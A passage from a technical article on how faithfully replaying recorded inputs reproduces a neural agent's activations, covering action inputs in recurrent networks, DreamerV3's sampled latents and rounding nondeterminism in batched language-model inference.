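| 2 | 3.1 / 2.1 | 1 | 2.6 / −0.6 | 3.2 |

An LSTM such as Wang and colleagues' agent falls between the two designs. The action enters through weighted sums, as in the additive design, but some of those sums set gates that multiply the old state. If a wrong action lowers a forget gate from 0.9 to 0.5, a cell value of 2 becomes 1 instead of 1.8, before the LSTM adds anything new.

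Schlegel and colleagues tested the designs in Ring World, a circle of ten positions where only one position shows a signal. The agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise and must track how far it is from the signal. Suppose it makes three clockwise moves from the signal at position 0. If a replay gives the agent one of these moves as anticlockwise, the moves add up to position 1 instead of 3. If all three are wrong, they add up to position 7. The observation is the same at all three positions, so the agent can't use it to correct the mistake until the signal appears again.

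After training, the researchers collected another 1,000 hidden states from each network and plotted them in two dimensions. The additive network's states separated strongly by the previous action, while the multiplicative network's states grouped mainly by the agent's position and separated only slightly by action. A replay with wrong actions would probably put many of the additive network's states in the wrong group, so a researcher could easily misread the plot.

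The action input helps only on some tasks. In a simple T-shaped maze, a GRU with no action input did slightly better than the other networks, and replaying that GRU requires only the observations. When the agent also had to turn to face different directions, the networks without action inputs could not learn the task.

### One wrong action and many

In the additive one-unit network, it is easy to follow an error over time. Let $e_t$ again be the replayed value minus the live one, with $a'$ for the action the replay supplies. Then

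$$e_t = 0.8\,e_{t-1} + 0.5\,(a'_{t-1} - a_{t-1}).$$

Supplying −1 instead of +1 for one action causes an error of size 1. If all later actions are correct, the error fades as an error from a wrong starting state does, falling to 0.107 after ten more steps.

If the replay makes the same mistake at every step, each step adds another 1 before the old error has faded. After $n$ steps, the size of the error is

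$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^{n-1} = 5\,(1 - 0.8^n).$$

The error is 4.46 after ten steps and approaches 5. Burn-in does not help, because the burn-in steps contain the same mistake. After R2D2's 40 burn-in steps, the error would be 4.999. Mistakes in alternating directions partly cancel, but they leave a lasting error of about 0.56.

If the agent chooses its own actions during replay, a tiny error in its state can also become permanent. Suppose every observation is 0 and the agent takes action +1 when its state is above 0 and −1 otherwise. In a live run that starts at 0.1, the agent keeps choosing +1 and its state climbs towards 2.5. In a replay that starts at −0.1, it keeps choosing −1 and its state falls towards −2.5, so the gap grows from 0.2 towards 5. With the recorded actions, the gap would instead shrink by a fifth at every step. Burn-in therefore works only if the replay uses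 the recorded actions.

### Coherent trajectories

Schlegel and colleagues write that the data used to analyse a recurrent agent must consist of coherent trajectories that the agent could experience in its environment. The third replay does not meet this requirement because its actions did not cause the outcomes that follow them.

A trajectory can be coherent even if its actions are bad or weren't chosen by the agent. The Ring World agents moved at random, but each observation still followed from the previous move. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* includes mistakes in its training data so that the policy can learn to recover from them. It executes a mixture of random and correct actions in a simulator, which computes the real outcome of each. Feeding a network such a history shows how it responds to those events, even if it never encountered them in a live run.

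*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) calls a setting "closed-loop" when a network's outputs influence its later inputs. The paper finds that networks with the same design learn differently in closed-loop and open-loop training. The third replay closes only half of the loop, because the new action returns to the network but never reaches the environment. To find out how the agent would have continued after a different action, a researcher has to carry out that action in the environment and record what happens.

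### A live experiment with false rewards

Searches of the research literature found no experiment that measures a trained agent's activations under contradictory inputs. The closest is a live experiment in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and colleagues, 2018). The agent chose between a safe arm that always paid 1 and a risky arm that paid 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. Instead of the reward, the network that chose the arms received the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected.

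With the weights frozen, the researchers falsified this input in three ways. They subtracted 4 when the risky arm gave a reward, subtracted 1 when the agent chose the safe arm, or added 1 when the risky arm gave no reward. The agent's choices shifted much as those of rats had in an earlier dopamine experiment. The rats chose a lever less often if researchers blocked dopamine when it gave a reward, and more often if they triggered dopamine when it gave none.

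Because the weights did not change, the false signals must have acted through the activations. The researchers reported the agent's choices but not the relative distance between its activations with and without the false signals. The game was also live, so each changed choice led to different rewards, which changed the activations further. Replaying one recorded run twice with the same actions, once with true signals and once with false ones, would isolate the false signals' direct effect on the activations.

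Even without false signals, replaying this agent requires more than a normal trajectory, which lacks the prediction error because a second LSTM estimates the expected reward during the run. The replay has to run that network too and repeat any changes the researchers made to its signal. Each episode begins with ten forced pulls, five on each arm. For those trials, the replay must use the arm the experiment imposed, even where the agent's probabilities favoured the other one.

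## DreamerV3: random draws inside the network

The bandit agent's network contains no randomness. DreamerV3, the agent that refreshes its saved states during training, samples part of its internal state at every step. An ordinary trajectory doesn't contain these samples, so a replay can compute different activations even when every observation and action is correct.

DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action, and trains its policy mainly on sequences that the world model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. When it acts in a real game, it doesn't generate these sequences, so a replay doesn't have to reproduce them.

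### How the agent samples its state

At each step, DreamerV3 computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

A GRU computes the recurrent state $h_t$ without new randomness. The encoder $q$ then computes probabilities from $h_t$ and the observation $o_t$, and the agent draws $z_t$ from those probabilities. This draw is the term $n_t$ in the general update. The policy $\pi$ receives both $h_t$ and $z_t$, and $z_t$ also enters the next recurrent state. The reward is not an input.

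The sampled part, $z_t$, is a group of categorical variables called latents, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. In the default 200-million-parameter model, $h_t$ has 8,192 units and each latent has 64 possible values. Smaller and larger versions use between 16 and 96 values per latent. The number of latents is the same at every size, but the paper doesn't give it. DreamerV2 had 32 latents with 32 values each, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The calculations below assume that DreamerV3 also has 32 latents.

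A new draw of $z_t$ can't affect $h_t$ or the layers that process the image at step $t$, because the network computes those first. It does affect the policy's activations at step $t$ and the recurrent state from step $t+1$ onwards.

DreamerV3 also has a second set of probabilities for the latents, which it predicts from $h_t$ alone and uses when it imagines trajectories. A replay has to use the encoder's probabilities instead. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) states this rule for a driving agent with the same kind of state, which samples from the encoder when it has real observations and from the prediction when it has none.

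### What one different draw does

A one-unit network with a single binary latent shows how a different draw spreads. Let

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + z_{t-1} + 0.5\,a_{t-1},$$

with $h_1 = 0$ and recorded actions 0, 1, 1 and 0. The live run draws the latent 1 at each of the first four steps. The replay draws 0 at step 2 and otherwise agrees.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
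| Live latent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Live state | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.34 | 3.672 |
| Replayed latent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Replayed state | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.54 | 3.032 |

The relative distance falls from 43% at step 3 to 17% at step 5, because the error fades just as an error from a wrong starting state does.

A replay that redraws the latent at each step keeps adding errors. If the latent is 1 with probability 0.9 at every step, the root-mean-square gap between two runs settles at about 0.71. Burn-in doesn't remove this gap, because the burn-in steps also need random draws.

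In DreamerV3, one different draw also makes later draws more likely to differ, because it changes $h_t$, which the encoder's probabilities depend on. For example, a latent that had a probability of 0.9 in the live run might have only 0.6 in the replay.

### How often a new draw matches

If a binary latent is 1 with probability 0.9, a new draw matches the live one 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), the same rate as for the bandit agent's resampled actions. The draws match for ten steps in a row about 14% of the time.

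The match improves when the observation nearly determines the latent. Suppose a latent records whether a door is open. If the image shows the door clearly, the encoder might give "open" a probability of 0.99, and two draws would agree 98% of the time. If the room is dark and the probability is 0.5, they would agree only half the time. A clear image also reduces the effect of earlier mismatches, since the encoder will give "open" a high probability even if $h_t$ is somewhat wrong.

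However, DreamerV3 never gives any value of a latent a probability of 1. Its probabilities are a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution, which keeps a term in its training loss from spiking. Each latent has 64 possible values, so the highest possible probability is 0.99 + 0.01/64, or about 0.9902. Two draws of a latent at this maximum agree 98.04% of the time. If all 32 latents are at the maximum, they all agree on 53% of steps, and the chance that they all agree for ten steps is about 0.2%. Even at these probabilities, the default model would usually produce a mismatch within the first few steps of a replay. Many of these mismatches would involve only one latent, so the change in the activations might be small.

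No published experiment seems to measure how much repeated replays of one DreamerV3 recording differ. An experiment could easily do this by replaying the recording 100 times with the same weights and reporting the relative distance between replays at each step, preferably alongside the live activations.

### Saving the latents

The most reliable remedy is to record each $z_t$ during the live run and reuse it in the replay instead of drawing again. The saved latents, together with the starting state, weights and actions, determine every $h_t$ up to rounding. The replay then needs the observations only to recompute the encoder's activations and probabilities.

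Each latent is a value between 1 and 64, which takes six bits, so the 32 latents take 24 bytes per step. By comparison, one Minecraft image of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours takes 12,288 bytes. The latents for a Minecraft episode of 36,000 steps, the longest the benchmark allows, would take less than a megabyte.

DreamerV3's learner overwrites the states in the replay buffer, so they can't replace such a log. The learner uses a stored state only to start the world model on each 64-step training sequence, then draws new latents for the steps that follow. New recordings enter the training batches first, so the learner may soon overwrite the states from the live run. On Atari and Minecraft, it trains on each recorded step about 32 times on average.

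The software may already make the live latents available. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* describes TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library whose data collector carries the sampled latents, the recurrent state and the action into the next step. A logging program could copy all three from the collector.

### Saving the seed

A seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom generator. The same generator with the same seed always produces the same sequence, so a few bytes could in principle replace all the saved latents. But several other things then have to stay the same:

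- **The generator:** DreamerV3's developers maintain their code in JAX, a numerical computing library. The JAX developer froystig, in *changes coming to JAX's RNG*, warned users that an update would make the same key (JAX's version of a seed) produce different values. The library's policy promises only "stability in distribution, not in value". The new behaviour became the default in version 0.5.0, according to JAX's documentation.
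- **The order of the draws:** JAX's design notes explain that programs sharing one generator must call it in the same order to get the same results. Suppose the live run used the first random number for a latent, the second for an action and the third for the next latent. A replay that takes its actions from the record and skips the second number would use it for the next latent instead.
- **The batch:** On Atari, DreamerV3 plays 16 games at once. If the software draws the latents for all of them in one call, replaying one game alone may give it different random numbers.
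- **The hardware:** Some generators produce the same values on different kinds of processor and others may not.
- **The probabilities:** The software compares random numbers with the encoder's probabilities to choose the latents. Suppose it chooses 1 whenever the random number is below the probability of 1. If the number is 0.89995, a live probability of 0.9000 gives 1, but a replayed probability of 0.8999 gives 0. A rounding difference can therefore change a latent even if the random numbers match.

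A replay that starts in the middle of a run also needs a count of the numbers the generator had already produced. TorchRL's seeded policy for DreamerV3 saves both the seed and a counter for the next draw.

Seeds are useful when nobody saved the latents and the whole software environment is still available. If a recording should remain usable after a software update, the latents are worth saving, since they take only 24 bytes per step.

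### Taking the most likely value

If neither the latents nor a usable seed is available, a replay can give each latent its most probable value. The replay is then repeatable, up to rounding, but it gets a latent wrong whenever the live run drew a less likely value.

Taking the most likely value matches the live draw at least as often as drawing a new value does. The table compares the two methods for the binary latent and for 32 DreamerV3 latents at their maximum certainty.

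| Method | Binary latent, one step | Ten steps | All 32 latents, one step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw | 82% | 14% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Most likely value | 90% | 35% | 73% | 4% |

More matches do not always mean a smaller error. In the one-unit network, always choosing 1 gives a typical error of 0.71, the same as drawing again. It makes fewer mistakes, but they all push the state upwards, so they add up instead of partly cancelling. Averages over many steps would also be too high by 0.5.

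*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) analyses DreamerV3 using the probabilities of the latents instead of a sampled value. It joins these 1,024 probabilities to the 512-number recurrent state. This removes the randomness of the current draw from the data, but the recurrent state still depends on the latents the network received at earlier steps, so two replays with different earlier draws would give different recurrent states and probabilities.

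### Replaying many times

Another option is to draw new latents in many replays and report the average and spread of the activations. In the one-unit network with a probability of 0.9, the replayed states eventually have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a probe gives the same answer in 98 of 100 replays, that answer probably doesn't depend much on the missing draws. If it gives one answer in 60 replays and another in 40, the recording isn't enough to determine what the live network represented.

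Even the average of many replays can be biased, because the recorded actions contain information about the live latents. Suppose a latent is 0 with probability 0.1. The agent jumps 90% of the time when the latent is 0 and 5% of the time when it is 1. If the recording shows a jump, the probability that the live latent was 0 is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

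Ordinary replays would still draw 0 only 10% of the time, because the encoder computes its probabilities before the agent chooses an action.

To correct this, a researcher can weight each replay by the probability it gives to the recorded actions. The weights multiply from step to step, so over a long run a few replays can end up with nearly all the weight, and the method may require very many replays. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, considered a similar weighting for another kind of internal randomness but mostly used saved draws instead, because the weighting took too much compute.

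### Dropout, noisy layers and batch normalisation

Hausknecht and Wagener studied dropout, which sets a random set of activations to zero during training. Software usually turns dropout off when running a trained network. But in their experiments, dropout was active while the agents collected training data, and the usual training code then drew a new random set of activations to zero when it processed the same observations again.

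Hausknecht and Wagener measured the effect by passing the same state through untrained networks twice, with dropout removing a different selection of activations each time. In a small network with four possible actions, the preferred action differed 18% of the time when dropout removed a tenth of the activations, 60% when it removed half, and 75% when it removed 90%. Two random choices among four actions would also differ 75% of the time. With a tenth of the activations removed, a small transformer's continuous actions differed by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.04 for a simpler network. They write that training makes these effects stronger.

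They fix this by saving each selection, called a mask, and applying it again. A mask needs one bit per activation and often takes less space than the observations or actions. On a simulated running task with a quarter of the activations removed, agents trained using the PPO algorithm with saved masks reached 82% of their score without dropout, compared with 21% when the masks changed. Hausknecht and Wagener note that the same approach works for hidden layers that rely on sampling, which would include DreamerV3's latents.

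Noisy layers add random noise to a network's weights to make an agent explore. The noise is active when the agent acts during training, but researchers often switch it off for evaluation. A replay therefore needs the noise saved from the training run, or no noise if the original run had it switched off.

Batch normalisation can make an activation depend on unrelated inputs, even though it involves no random draw. In training mode, it subtracts the current batch's average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A value of 3 becomes 0 in a batch of 1, 3 and 5, but about −1.22 in a batch of 3, 5 and 7. An agent normally acts in evaluation mode, where the layer uses fixed averages from training. If replay code leaves the network in training mode, the activations will depend on which steps the researcher processes together. If the agent did act in training mode, the replay needs to use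 the original batches.

DreamerV3 avoids both problems, because it has no dropout and uses a form of normalisation that treats each input separately.

### Newer models with sampled states

Many recent agents keep DreamerV3's sampled state. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two 2026 variants, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. The three train their latents differently but share a recurrent design, so replaying any of them requires the latents from the live run.

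Dreamer 4 uses a transformer to compress each video frame into continuous numbers, instead of drawing categorical latents as DreamerV3 does (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Random parts of the image are hidden from the transformer during training, but it receives the whole image when in use. To generate a new frame, the model starts from random noise and builds the frame in four steps, after adding a little noise to earlier frames. If an agent's software adds such noise to real frames during play, a replay needs the same noise.

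Sampling latents can also make a language model's activations depend on more than its tokens. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) adds a random latent with 65,536 possible values at every token, halfway up the network. A latent could determine, for example, whether a film review will be positive or negative before the model generates it. The lower half of the network depends only on the tokens, so a one-pass replay reproduces its activations up to rounding. The upper half also depends on the latents, which can be only partly inferred from the text.

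An ordinary one-pass replay of this model would also choose the latents differently from the original run. During generation, the model picks each latent at random, with all values equally likely. When it processes existing text, an encoder chooses latents that fit the text, and it can use later tokens to choose them. The upper layers' activations at one token can then depend on later tokens, but one-pass replay requires them to depend only on that token and earlier ones. Saving the latents takes two bytes per token, and a replay that inserts the saved values can still process the whole text in one pass.

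## Qwen3-235B: identical tokens and different rounding

The recorded tokens of an ordinary language model include the result of every random choice it made, so a replay has no other random choices to recover. If the weights also match, only the order of arithmetic can differ. That difference alone led Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to produce 80 different texts from one prompt.

### Why the order of addition matters

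Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) explains rounding using numbers with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but a computer with room for three digits stores 1250. If it then adds another 23.4, it gets 1273.4 and stores 1270. If it instead adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and adding 1230 gives 1276.8, which it stores as 1280. The stored total therefore depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

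Longer sums have more possible results. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

Language models usually store their activations in BF16. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

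GPUs avoid much of this error by adding in higher precision. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions GPUs carry out when running language models. They found that most of the addition happens in 32-bit arithmetic and that the GPU rounds to BF16 only when it stores a result, although attention also does some rounding partway through. Adding in a different order therefore changes a sum very slightly, but this can still push the sum past the midpoint between two BF16 numbers. For example, the GPU would store 1.003905 as 1 and 1.003907 as 1.0078.

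### Random threads or changing batches

According to a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues repeat, a computer may add the same numbers in a different order because the many parallel threads of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready, the order of addition changes from run to run.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not what happens in language models. It multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. A GPU runs each operation with a small program called a kernel, and the kernels that compute a language model's output normally add partial sums in a fixed order. If the batch of requests is exactly the same, the whole forward pass repeats bit for bit.

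A server rarely processes exactly the same batch twice, because it groups requests from many users and the size of the group depends on traffic. Kernels divide up their work differently for different batch sizes, which changes how they group their sums. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The gap was so large because the test used numbers as large as 1,000 whose products mostly cancelled out. It was the same on every run, since only the number of rows had changed.

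A kernel that avoids this problem has a property called batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which is about kernels written by AI, defines it formally. Let $B$ and $B'$ be any two batches that contain the same request, at position $i$ in one and position $j$ in the other. On the same hardware and software, a kernel $K$ is batch-invariant if

$$K(B)_i = K(B')_j \quad \text{in every bit.}$$

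Batch invariance requires that a request's result not depend on the size of the batch, the other requests in it, or the request's position among them. Many standard kernels meet only a weaker condition, position invariance, which requires the same result as long as the batch shape stays the same. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) lists the usual kernels for matrix multiplication and normalisation as position-invariant. With these kernels, a request's rounding can depend on how many other tokens are in the batch, but not on what those tokens are.

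A one-pass replay changes the shape even if the server was handling no other requests during the live run, because the live run processed one new token at a time and the replay processes thousands together. Thinking Machines Lab therefore requires results to be independent of how the software splits a sequence and of how many requests it handles at once.

### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

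Operations that treat each number separately are easy to make batch-invariant. The difficulty comes from three operations that add many numbers together.

Normalisation rescales a token's vector. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of its average squared entry, which requires summing the squares of all the entries. If the batch contains many tokens, each processor core can handle a whole vector. If there are only a few tokens, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each vector among several cores and combines their partial sums. This changes a sum from ((a + b) + c) + d to (a + b) + (c + d), which can change the rounding. Using the same method for every batch size prevents this but leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.

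In matrix multiplication, every output number is a sum, often of thousands of products. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns them to cores. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 × 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores. For very small batches, it may also switch to a different hardware instruction that adds in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab instead uses one configuration for every size.

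Estimates of how much batch-invariant kernels reduce speed vary. Thinking Machines Lab measured a speed about 20% lower than that of Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on one of the matrix shapes in Llama-3.1-8B and found a peak speed 63% lower.

Attention is harder because it also sums across the tokens of the sequence, so its result depends on how the software divides them. Suppose a kernel processes keys and values in blocks of 32, with 80 entries in the KV cache and 48 new tokens. If it handles cached and new entries separately, it needs three blocks for the cache (32, 32 and 16) and two for the new tokens (32 and 16), five in total. If it processes all 128 entries together, it needs four full blocks, so the same values are summed in different groups. To prevent this, Thinking Machines Lab writes the new keys and values into the cache before attention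 begins, so that the kernel always reads them in one continuous layout.

Rounding can also vary during decode. Each sequence has only one new query, so a fast kernel keeps the GPU busy by dividing the keys among cores. It might divide 1,000 keys into four groups of 250 in one batch and two groups of 500 in another. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the groups instead of their number, so 1,000 keys always form three groups of 256 and one of 232, however many tokens the model is processing.

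This is why prefill and decode usually round differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50. Standard software groups the request's keys differently than it would if it prefilled all 150 tokens, as in a one-pass replay.

### One prompt, eighty texts

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time with greedy decoding (a temperature of 0). The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

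All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end with the date of Feynman's birth and the word "in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Since the preceding tokens were the same in every run, only a numerical difference could have led to a different choice. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical to the end.

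The activations may have differed even at the start, where the tokens matched, because a slightly different activation usually leads to the same token. Gond and colleagues point out that two runs can produce identical tokens while their KV caches differ, and that these differences can affect later tokens.

The Feynman experiment used only one prompt, but Xin and colleagues found the same effect in a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They used greedy decoding at three levels of server traffic, with the standard settings of SGLang, a program for serving language models. Traffic changed the text on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. It changed the final answer less often, on 33 and 16 problems respectively.

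Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of batch size, number of GPUs and GPU type. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model produced different texts across them for more than 90% of MATH-500 problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the runs gave their chosen tokens before the texts diverged. Up to that point the runs had identical inputs, as a live run and its replay do, so the variation came from arithmetic alone. It was largest in BF16, smaller in FP16 (a 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits of precision), and close to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The variation tended to be larger with four GPUs than with two, and with small batches than with large ones. They suggest that with more GPUs, the additions can be ordered in more ways.

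### A rerun can branch, a replay cannot

Rerunning a language model means generating its tokens again from the original prompt. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, two runs had identical text up to a certain point, but their probabilities for the next token differed. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and the next token was "know". In the second, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the next token was "have". From then on, the two runs had different inputs.

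A replay of the first run can't branch, because it always uses the recorded "know". Its probabilities may still differ from the first run's by about three percentage points, as the second run's did.

The difference matters because texts rarely match again after they diverge. Gond and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests one at a time, with 512 tokens per answer, and then repeated the requests under normal traffic. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first mismatch. After that mismatch, most of the requests they plotted had almost no matching tokens before the next one. A researcher who reruns a long agent task to recover its activations is therefore likely to get the activations of a different text.

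*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) compares the two procedures directly using Soft Thinking, a method that feeds the model a weighted blend of several tokens instead of a single chosen one. A blend preserves small numerical differences that choosing one token would usually remove. Qwen2.5-7B answered 256 school mathematics problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8, and its answers differed on 21% of the problems. When both runs received the blends recorded in a reference run, the figure fell to 6%, so rounding alone still changed some answers. The model answered at most 30% of the problems correctly with this method, and the percentages could be quite different in a more accurate setup.

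### How rounding differences grow

Even when the tokens are fixed, a rounding difference can grow inside the network. Zhu and colleagues recorded tokens from a 32-bit run and fed them to the same model in lower precision. The error grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Each attention layer added new rounding error to the error from the layer below and to the errors in earlier tokens' keys and values.

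The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B on a set of medical, legal and financial problems. The middle column comes from replays with recorded tokens, and the last column comes from runs in which the model generated its own text.

| Precision | Mean squared error in the final activations | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0013 | 8.03% |
| FP16 | 0.000026 | 3.84% |
| 32-bit | 0.00000000016 | 0.01% |

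The typical error in BF16, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, is about seven times that in FP16 and nearly 3,000 times that in 32-bit arithmetic.

These figures compare each run with a 32-bit reference, but someone replaying a BF16 run wants to know how far apart two BF16 runs are. The two runs will typically be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the reference if their rounding errors are unrelated, and closer if they share many of the same errors. The full-bandwidth transformer gives a more direct comparison, since generation and a parallel pass that used the saved hidden states differed by about 1%.

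Small differences don't always grow. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B in 32-bit arithmetic. Most changes left the final activations identical because rounding erased them. A few caused sudden jumps that began in the early layers. The general pattern was the same in 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, though the changes disappeared at different sizes. A replay might therefore reproduce one token's activations to the last bit but not the next token's.

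Replaying recorded tokens limits how errors can build up over a long text. Every token enters the bottom layer with exactly the vector it had in the live run, and an error at one token can reach a later token only through attention, which also moves it up a layer. In a model with 40 layers, an error can therefore pass through at most 40 of them, however long the text is. A longer text does give later tokens more slightly wrong keys and values to use. The full-bandwidth transformer lacks this limit on layers because it returns each token's top-layer state to the bottom.

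The size of the errors in long texts is less certain. Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis used 32 medical questions with at most 1,024 generated tokens each, far fewer than an agent may produce in a long task.

### Getting identical bits

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much its deterministic kernels slow generation by having Qwen3-8B generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default.

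Thinking Machines Lab then tested whether a parallel pass could reproduce generation exactly. Reinforcement learning for language models includes a kind of replay, in which one program generates text and the training program processes the recorded tokens again to compute their probabilities. The lab compared the two programs' probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

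With ordinary software and a correction for the mismatch, the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. Without the correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. When both programs used matching arithmetic, the divergence was zero throughout, and training went smoothly without a correction. The divergence was measured only on output probabilities, but the activations inside the network should also match if both programs carry out the same operations in the same order.

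Another way to get identical bits is to keep the ordinary kernels and slice the computation as the live run did. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, does this for a model that generates video in short blocks. Training requires recomputing each recorded run, which an earlier method, Self Gradient Forcing, does with one attention call over the whole sequence. Its attention mask, which controls which positions each position can use, matches the live run's, but its kernel, shapes and order of addition do not. MirroS measured a relative distance of 3.99% between generation and this kind of replay.

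AgentGarten's own replay instead runs attention block by block, with the same shapes as during generation, and its results were bitwise identical. It was 5.4% faster and used 0.2% more memory. The two replays differed only in how they computed attention, so a correct mask does not guarantee that the activations will be close.

The equivalent for a language model would be to prefill the prompt in the same pieces and then feed in the recorded tokens one at a time, in batches of the original shape. With position-invariant kernels, dummy tokens could replace the other users' requests. *CoRun* (2026) similarly pads batches to fixed shapes to make live generation repeatable. To repeat an ordinary server's run, a researcher would need not only the recorded tokens but also a log of the batch size at every step, how much of the prompt came from the cache and, for some attention kernels, the lengths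 of the other sequences.

### Cheaper determinism

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs deterministic output. In Gond and colleagues' test with 11 requests, SGLang normally generated 931 tokens per second. When one request needed deterministic output, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary kernels. For each request that needs deterministic output, it then checks a fixed number of recent tokens by processing them again in a batch of fixed shape, which always gives the same rounding. If a token differs, LLM-42 discards it and everything after it, and continues from the checked version. It generated 911 tokens per second in the same test. Even when every request needed deterministic output, it had to recompute at most 11% of tokens.

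LLM-42 also replaces the KV cache entries from ordinary generation with those from the check, even when all the tokens agree. The live run computes two slightly different sets of activations for each checked token. The ordinary pass proposes the token, and later tokens use the keys and values from the check. To reproduce the activations from the check, a replay has to repeat the checks with the same windows and shapes. The activations from the ordinary pass still depend on the traffic at the time of the live run.

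Detent, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps many of the fast kernels. They observe that even batch-invariant kernels can cause differences, because the serving software chooses between kernels based on batch size. Detent finds the few values that influence this choice and fixes them in advance. It took 4% to 17% longer per generated token than standard software. On Llama-3.1-8B, with every request deterministic, LLM-42's median response time was four to five times Detent's.

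### Deterministic modes in late 2026

By late 2026, both vLLM and SGLang had deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels, but neither used them by default. A company might leave them off because they are slower. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the model, software and traffic. The slowdown was especially large when requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could process them.

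*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that DeepSeek uses to make training and generation agree bit for bit, with little loss of speed.

A deterministic mode on the server doesn't make a replay exact if the replay uses different kernels. Xin and colleagues recomputed the probabilities of tokens that Llama-3.1-8B had generated during 100 steps of training. With standard software for both generation and recomputation, between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens had exactly matching probabilities, depending on the step. Using SGLang's deterministic mode and a training program with its own batch-invariant kernels raised this only to between 9.9% and 63.9%. Each program gave repeatable results, but the two added numbers in different orders. When the training program used Detent's kernels and settings, the probabilities matched for every token.

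Xin and colleagues also tested replay after generation had finished. They recorded 512 solutions to school mathematics problems from each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and saved the random seeds used for sampling. For each model, all 512 solutions repeated bit for bit in different batches and with different parts of the prompt in the cache. Recomputing the probabilities of the recorded tokens also gave identical results for every solution.

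A researcher who plans to replay an agent's run therefore has to use batch-invariant kernels on the live server from the start, and record the software version, the deterministic settings and the number of GPUs along with the tokens. Detent guarantees matching bits only if all of these stay the same. Most deterministic modes also depend on the type of GPU, although *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that produces identical bits on different types of GPU.

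## Replaying recorded outputs on other GPUs and inference software

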